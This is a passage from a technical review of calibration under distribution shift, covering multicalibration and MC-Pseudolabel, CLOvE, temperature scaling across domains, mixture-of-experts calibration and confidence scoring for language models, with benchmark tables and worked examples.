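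In the two-bit example, when the stable feature is positive, the spurious feature agrees with the outcome in 85% of cases, whether the outcome is positive or negative. The domains' density ratios are therefore uncorrelated with the outcome, and the stable-feature predictor passes. The pooled predictor outputs 0.944 only when both features are positive. In these cases, the spurious feature agrees with the outcome exactly when the outcome is positive, so the density ratios are strongly correlated with the outcome.

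The choice of group functions also involves a trade between accuracy and invariance. For the best predictor based on a representation Φ, Wu and colleagues split the space into two parts:

- **Functions of Φ and the outcome.** A predictor that is multicalibrated for these is at least as accurate on the source as the best predictor based on Φ.
- **Density ratios of the features given Φ and the outcome.** A predictor that is multicalibrated for these stays invariant when the other features change their relation to the outcome, provided Φ and the outcome keep their joint distribution.

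Suppose Φ is a selection of features used to predict income. Adding working hours to Φ makes the first part richer, so the predictor has to use hours. It also shrinks the second part, so the predictor loses its protection against a change in how hours relate to income. If Φ contains every feature, the second part contains only constants and offers no protection.

### The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm

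Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm called MC-Pseudolabel to find a predictor that is multicalibrated for joint groups. The analyst must first construct group functions. If the data come with domain labels, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the domain d from both the features x and the outcome y, then uses weighted sums of the estimated probabilities Pr[d | x, y] as the group functions. Training this classifier resembles estimating a propensity score, except that the classifier also uses y.

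An analyst without domain labels can fit a simple model and use two group functions, a constant and the model's squared error on each case. This approach assumes that any hidden minority group is concentrated among the cases that the simple model predicts badly.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinarily trained model and sort its predictions into bins. Wu and colleagues use as many bins as they can while keeping 90% of the cases in bins of at least 30.
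2. Within each bin, run a linear regression of the outcome on the group functions. The fitted values are the pseudolabels.
3. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the features alone.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the reduction in squared error from step 2 stops shrinking, then return the binned predictions.

Step 3 is necessary because the pseudolabels depend on the outcome, which isn't yet known for a new case. If the group functions use only features, the pseudolabels can serve as the new predictions, and the algorithm becomes LSBoost.

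When the algorithm stops, the analyst can check the result. If step 2 lowers the squared error by at most α/B, the current predictor's multicalibration error is at most α for every function in the class whose square never exceeds B. The reasoning is the same as for LSBoost.

This check doesn't guarantee that the algorithm reaches a small α. LSBoost must eventually stop because each round lowers its squared error, but retraining on pseudolabels can raise the error, so the same argument doesn't apply here. If the class contains 1 and y, the regression reproduces the outcomes, and retraining on them gives back the original model.

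The algorithm can also get stuck even when a suitable predictor exists, as a calculation for the two-bit example shows. Suppose the algorithm starts from the pooled predictor, which gives each combination of features its own score. When both features are positive, the domain probabilities depend only on the outcome, so a regression on those probabilities predicts the outcome perfectly. The same happens at the other three scores. Every pseudolabel then equals the true outcome, and retraining returns the pooled predictor every round. The check detects this failure because step 2 keeps removing all of the squared error.

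Wu and colleagues developed the algorithm for continuous outcomes and left classification to future work. With a continuous outcome, many combinations of features can share a score, so the group functions needn't determine the outcome within a bin.

### Convergence with normal data

The algorithm provably converges in one setting, where the features and the outcome are jointly normal. The example with x₁ and x₂ illustrates this convergence when the group functions are the constant and y − x₂ and the algorithm starts from the most accurate predictor, (x₁ + x₂)/2.

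The regression in step 2 can use y − x₂ to replace the noisy x₂ with y, so the pseudolabel is (x₁ + y)/2. To predict this from the features, the model in step 3 replaces y with its best guess, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the result is ¾x₁ + ¼x₂. The next round gives ⅞x₁ + ⅛x₂, and the weight on x₂ keeps halving until only x₁ is left. (These formulas omit a common scaling factor that tends to 1.)

In general, each round multiplies the weight on the spurious features by a constant M, apart from the same kind of scaling. M is the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the spurious features explain once the stable features are known. In this example, M is ½. Wu and colleagues note that the rate doesn't depend on the number of features. The algorithm is slower when the spurious features add more predictive information to the stable ones. If they add none, M is 0 and one round is enough. If M is 0.95,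 halving the weight takes about 14 rounds.

The theorem allows the model in step 3 to be any function of the features and leaves out the error from binning. It also assumes that the group functions come from the second part of the space for the right Φ, which in effect means that the analyst has already separated stable features from spurious ones. With real data, that information has to come from the domain classifier.

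### Tests on income, poverty and ship power

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that common benchmarks mainly measure performance under covariate shift and leave concept shift largely untested. Wu and colleagues therefore included datasets in which the relation between features and outcome changes.

Their clearest test uses census data on Californians' incomes. The training domains are people in science, protective services and education, and the target is people in the military. Average incomes are similar in all four occupations, but the correlation between income and weekly working hours is 0.38, 0.51 and 0.59 in the training domains and −0.30 in the military. A model that learns to associate long hours with high pay will do badly on the target.

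The second dataset, PovertyMap, is used to estimate wealth from satellite images. The training domains are urban and rural areas, and the test images come from different countries. The measure is the correlation between predicted and true wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.

Wu and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method. The table shows results for the setting that did best on held-out source data and for the one that did best on target data, which an analyst facing a new population wouldn't have. CLOvE, from Wald and colleagues, penalises miscalibration on each domain during training, and Group DRO focuses training on the domain with the highest error. Lower is better for income and higher is better for poverty. The figures after ± are standard errors.

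| Method | Income error, source-chosen | Income error, target-chosen | Poverty correlation, source-chosen | Poverty correlation, target-chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.452 ± 0.012 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| IRM | 0.466 ± 0.002 | 0.465 ± 0.002 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.08 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.450 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| Group DRO | 0.481 ± 0.035 | 0.433 ± 0.013 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
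| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.411 ± 0.011 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| Trained on the target | | 0.332 ± 0.001 | | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

On income, MC-Pseudolabel lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.487 to 0.428, closing 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the target. It also beat CLOvE, the best of the other methods when settings were chosen on source data. The standard errors come from three repeats with the same target occupation, so they don't measure how much the gain would vary across occupations. Ordinary training also improved substantially, to 0.452, when its settings were chosen on the target.

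On PovertyMap, the gain from 0.48 to 0.50 is well within the uncertainty. The standard errors partly reflect differences in difficulty between the five data splits, so comparing methods split by split might be more sensitive. CLOvE had the highest correlation, 0.51, when settings were chosen on target data, but it fell to 0.46 when they were chosen on source data and to 0.42 when the choice was based on the worst training domain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of CLOvE's penalty, whose best value depends on the shift. MC-Pseudolabel has no such setting. The explanation is plausible, but the drops in CLOvE's correlation are also within the uncertainty.

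In the third dataset, VesselPower, the outcome is a merchant ship's power consumption, simulated by a physics model. The dataset has no domain labels, so the group functions came from the errors of a simple model. The target data cover different times and wind speeds from the training data. MC-Pseudolabel's error was 1.61 ± 0.20 megawatts, compared with 1.92 ± 0.23 for ordinary training and 1.69 for the two next-best methods, so this gain is uncertain too.

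On VesselPower, MC-Pseudolabel's error on held-out source data predicted its error on the target data well. Across settings and random seeds, source error explained 96% of the variance in target error, compared with 50% for ordinary training. If this holds elsewhere, it would make it much easier to choose settings without target data.

A simulation with nine stable features and one spurious feature supports the same point. The spurious feature was the outcome multiplied by 1.25 or 0.75 in the training domains and by −1 in the target domain, plus a little noise. Most of the other methods did well only within a narrow range of settings. MC-Pseudolabel roughly matched their best results without an extra setting to tune.

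None of these results measures calibration on the target. Root-mean-square error combines calibration with how well the predictions separate cases. Correlation barely reflects calibration, since predictions that were each half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

### Prediction sets

Guarantees under joint group functions are easier to achieve for prediction sets than for scores. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) build sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average under each group function. By contrast, Ye and Li's transfer theorem requires a density ratio that depends only on features.

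The method starts with a score for how badly each possible outcome fits the model's prediction. On held-out data, it uses quantile regression to fit a threshold for this score as a weighted sum of the group functions. For a new case, it tries every possible outcome and keeps those whose score is below the threshold. The threshold can depend on the outcome because the method supplies a candidate outcome each time. A predictor has to choose one prediction before the outcome is known, so calibrating it for the same group functions can be impossible.

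In the scan example, the finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Suppose every patient with the finding gets a set that contains "sick", and a random half of these sets also contain "healthy". Every patient without the finding gets a set that contains "healthy", and a random half of these also contain "sick". The sets then contain the true outcome for 90% of sick patients (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and, by symmetry, 90% of healthy ones. Coverage is therefore 90% whether half of all patients are sick or only a tenth, although no imperfect score could be calibrated at both base rates. However, half of all patients get a set containing both outcomes, which does not help a doctor.

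With d group functions and n held-out cases, the error in weighted coverage scales roughly as √(d/n) times the largest weight, so handling shifts towards rare groups still takes a lot of data. In tests on income prediction and toxic comments, Bairaktari and colleagues found that their method consistently kept within-group coverage closest to the intended level.

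## Tests on domains left out of training

Calibrating a model on several domains might make its answers on a new domain right more often, make its probabilities better match how often it is right, or both. An experiment can show one improvement without the other. In the two best-known sets of experiments, Wald and colleagues mainly reported accuracy on unseen domains, while Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, reported calibration.

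Models still lose calibration on new domains. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has completed its task. Its ECE was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot arm and 0.148 on unseen domains, where it often underestimated the chance of success.

Most of these papers calculate ECE from a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. By this standard, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8.

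### Selecting a model by its calibration

An analyst choosing among many trained models usually keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. This can favour models that rely on spurious features. Wald and colleagues propose setting a minimum accuracy and choosing, among the models that reach it, the one with the lowest ECE averaged over the training domains. The analyst recalibrates every model before comparing ECE, because if a model's scores are wrong in the same way in every domain, a single remapping of the scores corrects them.

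They tested this on Colored MNIST with candidate models from ordinary training, IRMv1 and their own method, CLOvE. Shape and colour agreed with the outcome as often as in the original two-bit example. The model with the highest accuracy in the training domains was 85% accurate in those domains but only 11% accurate in the new one. With the minimum accuracy set slightly below 75%, selecting by ECE gave a model that was 65% accurate in the new domain.

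Across 300 models, average ECE on the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

The choice of minimum accuracy matters a great deal. When Wald and colleagues required more than 75%, the selected model's accuracy in the new domain dropped sharply, because predicting from shape alone can't do better than 75%. They knew this limit from how the dataset was constructed. A hospital doesn't know how accurate an invariant predictor of its patients' outcomes could be, so it would have to guess where to set the minimum.

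### Correcting scores for the worst domain

An analyst who already has a model can adjust its scores instead. Ordinary isotonic regression finds the order-preserving adjustment with the lowest Brier score on the pooled data. Wald and colleagues' robust version minimises the highest Brier score in any training domain:

$$\min_z \; \max_d \; \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i \in d} \big(z(f(x_i)) - y_i\big)^2.$$

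Here z is the order-preserving adjustment, and n_d is the number of cases in domain d. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

This method can still increase the largest calibration error across domains, because the Brier score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 risk of illness for every patient, and 85% of patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. With equal numbers from each, ordinary isotonic regression leaves the prediction at 0.9, which is off by 0.05 in both hospitals. For predictions near these values, the first hospital has the higher Brier score because its outcomes are less predictable. The robust version therefore minimizes only that hospital's Brier score, which lowers the prediction to 0.85. This removes the error in the first hospital but increases it to 0.10 in the second.

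### The CLOvE penalty

Adjusting scores can't stop a model from using a spurious feature. CLOvE, short for Calibration Loss Over Environments, changes the model itself by adding a penalty for miscalibration on each domain to the usual training loss. For case i, let r_i be the model's confidence, and let c_i be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

$$\sum_d \frac{1}{n_d^2} \sum_{i,j \in d} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j), \qquad k(r, r') = e^{-2.5(r-r')^2}.$$

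The function k is 1 for two cases with the same confidence and smaller for cases further apart, so errors in opposite directions at different confidence levels can't fully cancel, but the penalty for them is small. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 on half of a domain's cases and gets 70% of them right, and has a confidence of 0.9 on the other half and gets 80% right. The average error is zero, but the penalty is about 0.001, compared with about 0.009 if the model were underconfident by 0.1 at both levels.

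With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the model's confidence is calibrated on every training domain. This condition is slightly weaker than multi-domain calibration as defined earlier, because scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as a confidence of 0.9. Suppose equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 80% of the first group are ill but none of the second. The model is then right 90% of the time, so the penalty is zero even though both scores are 0.1 too high.

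Wald and colleagues tested CLOvE on a version of Colored MNIST with parameters that make IRMv1 fail. When colour was the stable feature and shape the spurious one, most CLOvE models had nearly the same log loss in the new domain as the best invariant predictor. When the roles were reversed, CLOvE had trouble finding the invariant predictor. Shape then disagreed with the outcome only 5% of the time, about as often as the networks misread a digit. With the original parameters, both methods found nearly invariant models, and IRMv1 found them more often across random settings.

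### Accuracy on satellite images and at a fifth hospital

Wald and colleagues then used WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. One task is to classify satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Models are scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The other task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five Dutch hospitals. The models were trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from the fifth, which look the most distinctive.

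The table shows average accuracy in percent over four runs, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. DeepCORAL makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains.

| Task and training method | Original | Ordinary isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite, ordinary training | 32.6 (1.6) | 33.1 (2.1) | 37.2 (3.5) | 44.2 (1.8) |
| Satellite, DeepCORAL | 31.7 (1.0) | 31.8 (1.0) | 33.9 (1.6) | 40.1 (0.9) |
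| Satellite, IRM | 31.3 (1.2) | 31.8 (1.6) | 34.4 (1.5) | 42.2 (1.4) |
| Hospital, ordinary training | 66.7 (14.4) | 71.2 (8.9) | 71.2 (8.6) | 75.8 (4.9) |
| Hospital, DeepCORAL | 72.4 (4.4) | 76.0 (5.4) | 76.8 (6.5) | 80.0 (3.9) |
| Hospital, IRM | 70.9 (6.8) | 73.3 (6.6) | 73.4 (6.9) | 74.0 (6.1) |

On satellite images, CLOvE raised the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model by 11.5 points, which is large compared with the standard error of about 1.2 if the runs are independent. The corresponding gain at the hospital is 9.1 points with a standard error of about 7.6, so it could be mostly due to chance. These standard errors measure only the variation between runs. How much the gain would vary between hospitals can't be estimated from a single test hospital.

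Isotonic regression doesn't change how patients are ranked, so on a yes-or-no task it can change answers only by moving the cutoff. Its gain at the hospital therefore came from a better cutoff, not from relying less on spurious features. The robust version did no better there than the ordinary one.

CLOvE may have reduced the use of spurious features, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its penalty. Wald and colleagues applied the penalty while retraining the top layers of each trained model on additional data from the validation set. A fairer baseline would have retrained the same layers on the same data without the penalty.

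At the hospital, models with a lower average ECE on the training domains tended to be more accurate, which fits the theory. But none of these figures measure the models' calibration in the new domain.

### Predicting a temperature for each image

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct a neural network's confidence. A network produces a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant T before the conversion. For example, if two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, using T = 2 lowers the network's confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the correction can improve calibration without changing accuracy.

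The usual method chooses the T with the lowest log loss on the pooled data. If a network is overconfident on blurry images and about right on clear ones, a single temperature is a compromise that suits neither. Yu and colleagues instead predict a temperature for each image:

1. Fit a separate temperature on held-out data from each domain.
2. Label every image with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression that predicts this label from the features in the network's last hidden layer.
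3. For a new image, use the regression to predict a temperature and divide the raw scores by it.

A new image doesn't need a domain label, but the network's overconfidence must be predictable from the image's features. If the network produces the same features for images from two hospitals but makes more mistakes at one of them, the regression has to give both hospitals the same temperature.

Yu and colleagues support the approach with a bound much like those for domain adaptation. It limits the average gap between the learned confidence and that of the best correction for the new domain to the sum of four terms:

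- the average gap on the training domains, weighted to make their mixture resemble the new domain
- half of a measure of how far the new domain's features still differ from that mixture
- the lowest combined error that any single correction achieves on the mixture and the new domain
- an allowance for limited data.

The third term plays the role of λ in the impossibility results, and nobody can measure it without outcomes from the new domain. The bound also applies to any correction method, so it doesn't explain why a linear regression on temperatures should work well.

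### Calibration on unseen image domains

The experiments used three datasets. The cell images come from different laboratory experiments, of which four were used for calibration and 14 were unseen. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, at five levels of severity. Each combination of corruption and severity is a domain, and so is the set of clean photographs. The landmark photographs are grouped by contributor, with 30 contributors used for calibration and 14 unseen. The table gives the average ECE within each unseen domain.

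| Images | Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells | ResNet-50 | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Cells | ResNeXt-50 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| Cells | DenseNet-121 | 0.245 | 0.131 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-Base | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Landmarks | ResNet-50 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

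The method reduced the error on cell images by about 80% for ResNet-50. It reduced error much less on other data, partly because there was less error to remove. Predicted temperatures beat a single temperature on more than half of the unseen domains in each dataset and were slightly worse on the rest. The largest gains came where the single temperature did badly. Replacing the linear regression with more flexible methods made little difference.

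Yu and colleagues also compared the network's average confidence in each unseen domain with its accuracy there. For ResNet-50 on cell images, the average gap was 0.137 with one temperature, almost as large as the ECE of 0.138. Nearly all of the miscalibration therefore came from average confidence that was too high or too low for a domain, which a better temperature can fix. On ImageNet-C, predicted temperatures reduced this gap from 0.040 to 0.017, a larger improvement than in the ECE. Some of the remaining ECE may be noise, because they divided each domain's images among 100 bins.

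### Later comparisons

Later work complicates both sets of early results. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compared ordinary training with five practical versions of IRM. Yoshida and Naganuma measured how much ECE varied across the training and test domains, reasoning that an invariant model should be equally overconfident in every domain.

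On three image datasets, the methods' average accuracy in the unseen domain ranged only from 75.0% to 78.1%, but the consistency of their calibration differed a lot. IRMv1 had the highest accuracy and the least consistent calibration, with an ECE variance of 31 squared percentage points, compared with 13 for ordinary training. IB-IRM, which adds a penalty that compresses the network's features, had a variance of 9. Yoshida and Naganuma single it out as the most consistent, although IRM Game had a slightly lower average variance. These differences are uncertain because each figure comes from three runs and some of the spreads are nearly as large as the variances.

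But equal ECEs don't prove invariance. In the example where a score of 0.9 means a risk of 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the ECE is 0.05 in both, so its variance is zero even though the predictor isn't invariant. Yoshida and Naganuma rule out this case by assuming that networks are overconfident in every domain. That assumption doesn't always hold, since *RoboJev*'s model underestimated success on unseen domains.

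On the more realistic datasets, they also found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in the unseen domain. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, strengthening the IRMv1 penalty improved calibration when the correlation between colour and label was reversed.

Roschewitz and colleagues asked which calibration methods work when the analyst doesn't have several domains to calibrate on. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, using data that included mammograms and wildlife photographs. They didn't test multi-domain temperature scaling because it requires calibration domains that capture the coming shift, which they consider "highly impractical".

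Their best correction for single models was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. The textures probably help by lowering the model's overall confidence, which would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

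The advice changes for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, and calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average. Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration regardless of the correction used. Yu and colleagues report that their method also outperformed ensembles, but they didn't compare it with the simpler correction of temperature scaling with textures.

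### Mixtures of experts

Many large models consist of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets on a given case. In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) show that whether calibrating every expert is enough to calibrate the whole model depends on the router.

Hard routing sends each case to a single expert. If every expert is calibrated on its own cases, the whole model is calibrated too, and it stays calibrated if some experts start to receive more cases, for the same reason as with mixtures of training domains. This requires the outcome rate at each score from each expert to stay the same, so a change in the mix of patients who get a given score from one expert can still break calibration.

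Under soft routing, the model's score is a weighted average of the experts' scores, which can be miscalibrated even if every expert is calibrated. Suppose half of all cases have the outcome. Expert A relies on a feature that agrees with the outcome 90% of the time, and expert B on one that agrees 70% of the time. The features are independent given the outcome. Both experts are calibrated, and the router always gives A a weight of 1/3 and B 2/3.

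| Expert A | Expert B | Combined score | True rate | Share of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

When the experts agree, the combined score is not extreme enough, even without any shift. When they disagree, the combined score of 0.50 is right on average only because the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. If cases where A scores higher become three times as common as the reverse, the outcome rate at 0.50 rises to 0.65.

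Wong and colleagues prove that a soft-routed model stays calibrated under every shift of this kind only if the combined score is right for each set of weights and expert scores. To get closer to this, they train the model with extra weight on the cases it predicts badly. A case with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(ηL), where η sets how strongly the weight grows with the loss.

The method was trained on three styles from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested on the fourth. The "calibrated experts" column gives results for a soft-routed model whose experts each have their own temperature.

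| Unseen style | ECE, single network | ECE, soft routing | ECE, calibrated experts | ECE, reweighted training | Accuracy, soft routing | Accuracy, reweighted training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Paintings | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.088 | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| Cartoons | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.108 | 73.2% | 72.3% |
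| Sketches | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 66.7% | 66.6% |

Calibrating the experts helped a little on three styles and not at all on sketches. Reweighted training reduced the ECE on all four, but it lowered accuracy on paintings by 7.5 points. A milder version, which adds weight mainly where the experts disagree, lowered accuracy there by only 3.5 points and had an even lower ECE of 0.075.

These results don't show that soft routing was the main problem. A single network was about as badly calibrated, and an unseen style probably disrupts each expert's own calibration too. The models were also small, with four experts. Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist or get worse in larger models but haven't tested this.

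### Why the results differ

The results depend partly on the choice of metric. With a single temperature, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.011 on the pooled data from the ImageNet-C calibration domains but an average ECE of 0.058 within each domain, because errors in different domains cancelled in the pooled data. The metric can also change which method looks better. On unseen ImageNet-C domains, predicted temperatures gave ViT-Base a slightly lower average ECE than a single temperature did, but a slightly higher pooled ECE (0.021 against 0.019).

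Studies also differ in how much they use the target data to choose settings. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training each model once it reached a certain accuracy on the training domains, and they chose this threshold to make the methods' test accuracies similar. This makes the comparison of calibration fairer, but an analyst without target outcomes couldn't do it. The strength of CLOvE's penalty is similarly hard to choose without target outcomes if, as Wu and colleagues argued, its best value depends on the shift.

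It is less clear how much the number of domains matters. Training on four hospitals was enough for a large gain on cell images, though the linear theorems would require far more domains for a model with many spurious features. On landmarks, 30 domains brought only a small gain. More domains may help mainly because one of them is then more likely to resemble the target. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) found that a calibrator's training data covered unseen tasks better when it came from more datasets and language models.

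The distance to the new domain probably explains more. In the main ImageNet-C test, Yu and colleagues calibrated on clean images and the mildest and most severe corruptions, so the unseen domains lay in between. In a harder test, they calibrated on clean images and the four milder levels and tested on the most severe one:

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
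| ResNet-50 | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 0.091 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| ViT-Base | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.062 |

Applying a single temperature left three of the four networks worse calibrated than no correction did. Predicted temperatures still improved three of the four networks, but EfficientNet-b1 was best calibrated with no correction. Yu and colleagues suggest that its pretraining had already made it robust to severe corruption.

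More training domains can also improve accuracy without improving calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested classifiers on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Classifiers trained on three styles were more accurate on the fourth than classifiers trained on one. But when the unseen style was art or clip art, the two most distinctive, those trained on one style had a lower ECE after calibration.

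Domains that look different can need the same correction. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that when language models were overconfident by a similar amount on two datasets of their answers, a correction learned on the first worked nearly as well on the second as one learned on the second itself.

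## Language models and text classifiers

An analyst can group patients using columns in their records, such as age and sex. Questions typed into a language model have no such columns, so to multicalibrate the model's confidence in its answers, the analyst first has to come up with features of the text that help predict when the model is wrong.

The density ratio between two sets of prompts is even harder to model. Almost no prompt appears twice, and overlap is extremely thin because a classifier can usually tell trivia questions from questions about politics with near certainty. If it is 99% sure of each prompt's source, almost every trivia question gets a weight of about 0.01, and the few that look political get a weight of about 99. In practice, researchers describe prompts by a few dozen groups and rely on those groups to capture whatever differs between the two sets.

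### Building groups from text

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, started from simple confidence scores. One comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two words. Even if such a score is calibrated on average, it could be too high for citations to academic papers and too low for the capitals of US states. They built groups in two ways:

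- **Clustering.** A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each cluster of embeddings becomes a group.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** A language model answers questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. Each question defines a group that people can easily interpret, but answering the questions takes extra computation for every new prompt.

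The standard audit-and-correct algorithm overfitted, partly because many combinations of group and score contained few cases. Detommaso and colleagues' version, IGLB, corrects larger sets of cases, such as all those in a group with a score below 0.6. It stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the language models date from 2022 and 2023. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, IGLB lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.225. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin without using groups, already lowered it to 0.230.

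Topics may be the wrong groups for finding a model's errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second model read each chain of thought and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered two different answers.

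In one example, a predictor multicalibrated on topics assigned 70–80% confidence to 87 answers about computer security, and 75% of them were right. But among the 34 answers whose reasoning had seriously considered several options, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the other 53. Across four benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The method requires only that the written reasoning help predict errors, not that it reflect how the model reached its answer.

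Adding groups can also make the final predictor worse. In another example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common kinds of question have accuracies of 1, 0 and 0.6, and starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2. If there is also a group of all questions, the algorithm raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8, because that is the largest improvement available. All three kinds then have the same score, and the algorithm stops because the remaining bias is within the permitted error. Every correction lowered the squared error, but the final predictor is much worse than the one with fewer groups.

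Groups can also come from a model's internal representation of the text. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses such groups to correct language models that judge which of two answers is better. For instance, if a judge overrates long answers and its representation encodes length, multicalibration can find and reduce the bias. The method reduced known biases and improved the judges' performance on five datasets.

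### Confidence in generated code

Code is a convenient test case because running it shows whether it works. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) collected 171,420 programs from three open models and labelled each program correct if it passed all its tests. Before multicalibration, a program's confidence score was the average probability the model gave the tokens it wrote, including its reasoning. They grouped the programs by complexity, length and programming language.

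The table gives the Brier skill score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the base rate. "Group regression" adds a constant for each group to the starting score, which guarantees multiaccuracy but not multicalibration.

| Benchmark | Model | Uncalibrated | Histogram binning | Group regression | IGLB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
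| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −1.63 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.67 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

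IGLB beat histogram binning in every case, by 0.19 on average. Group regression did equally well on average, so most of the gain seems to come from using group membership rather than from calibrating each group at every score. However, IGLB had the lowest calibration error within most groups. The older audit-and-correct algorithm that IGLB improves on did worse than histogram binning in seven of the eight cases.

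The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, is probably less useful than it looks. Campos and colleagues report that this model failed mainly when it produced no executable code. Grouping by length probably identifies many of these cases, but a programmer would notice missing code without a confidence score.

Campos and colleagues didn't test shifted data. They split each benchmark by problem, so the calibration and test sets covered similar languages and difficulties. Their results for Rust suggest that a new programming language could cause serious miscalibration. After ordinary Platt scaling, Qwen3-Coder's confidence on Rust problems in McEval was still off by about 0.5 (root mean square). IGLB reduced this to about 0.19, but its calibration data included Rust programs.

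### Estimating how common a category is

Researchers also use language models to label thousands of texts and estimate what share belongs to some category, such as posts that contain a threat. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) describes the usual way to correct for labelling errors. People check a small sample, which gives the model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If the model flags a share q of all texts, the estimated true share is

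$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

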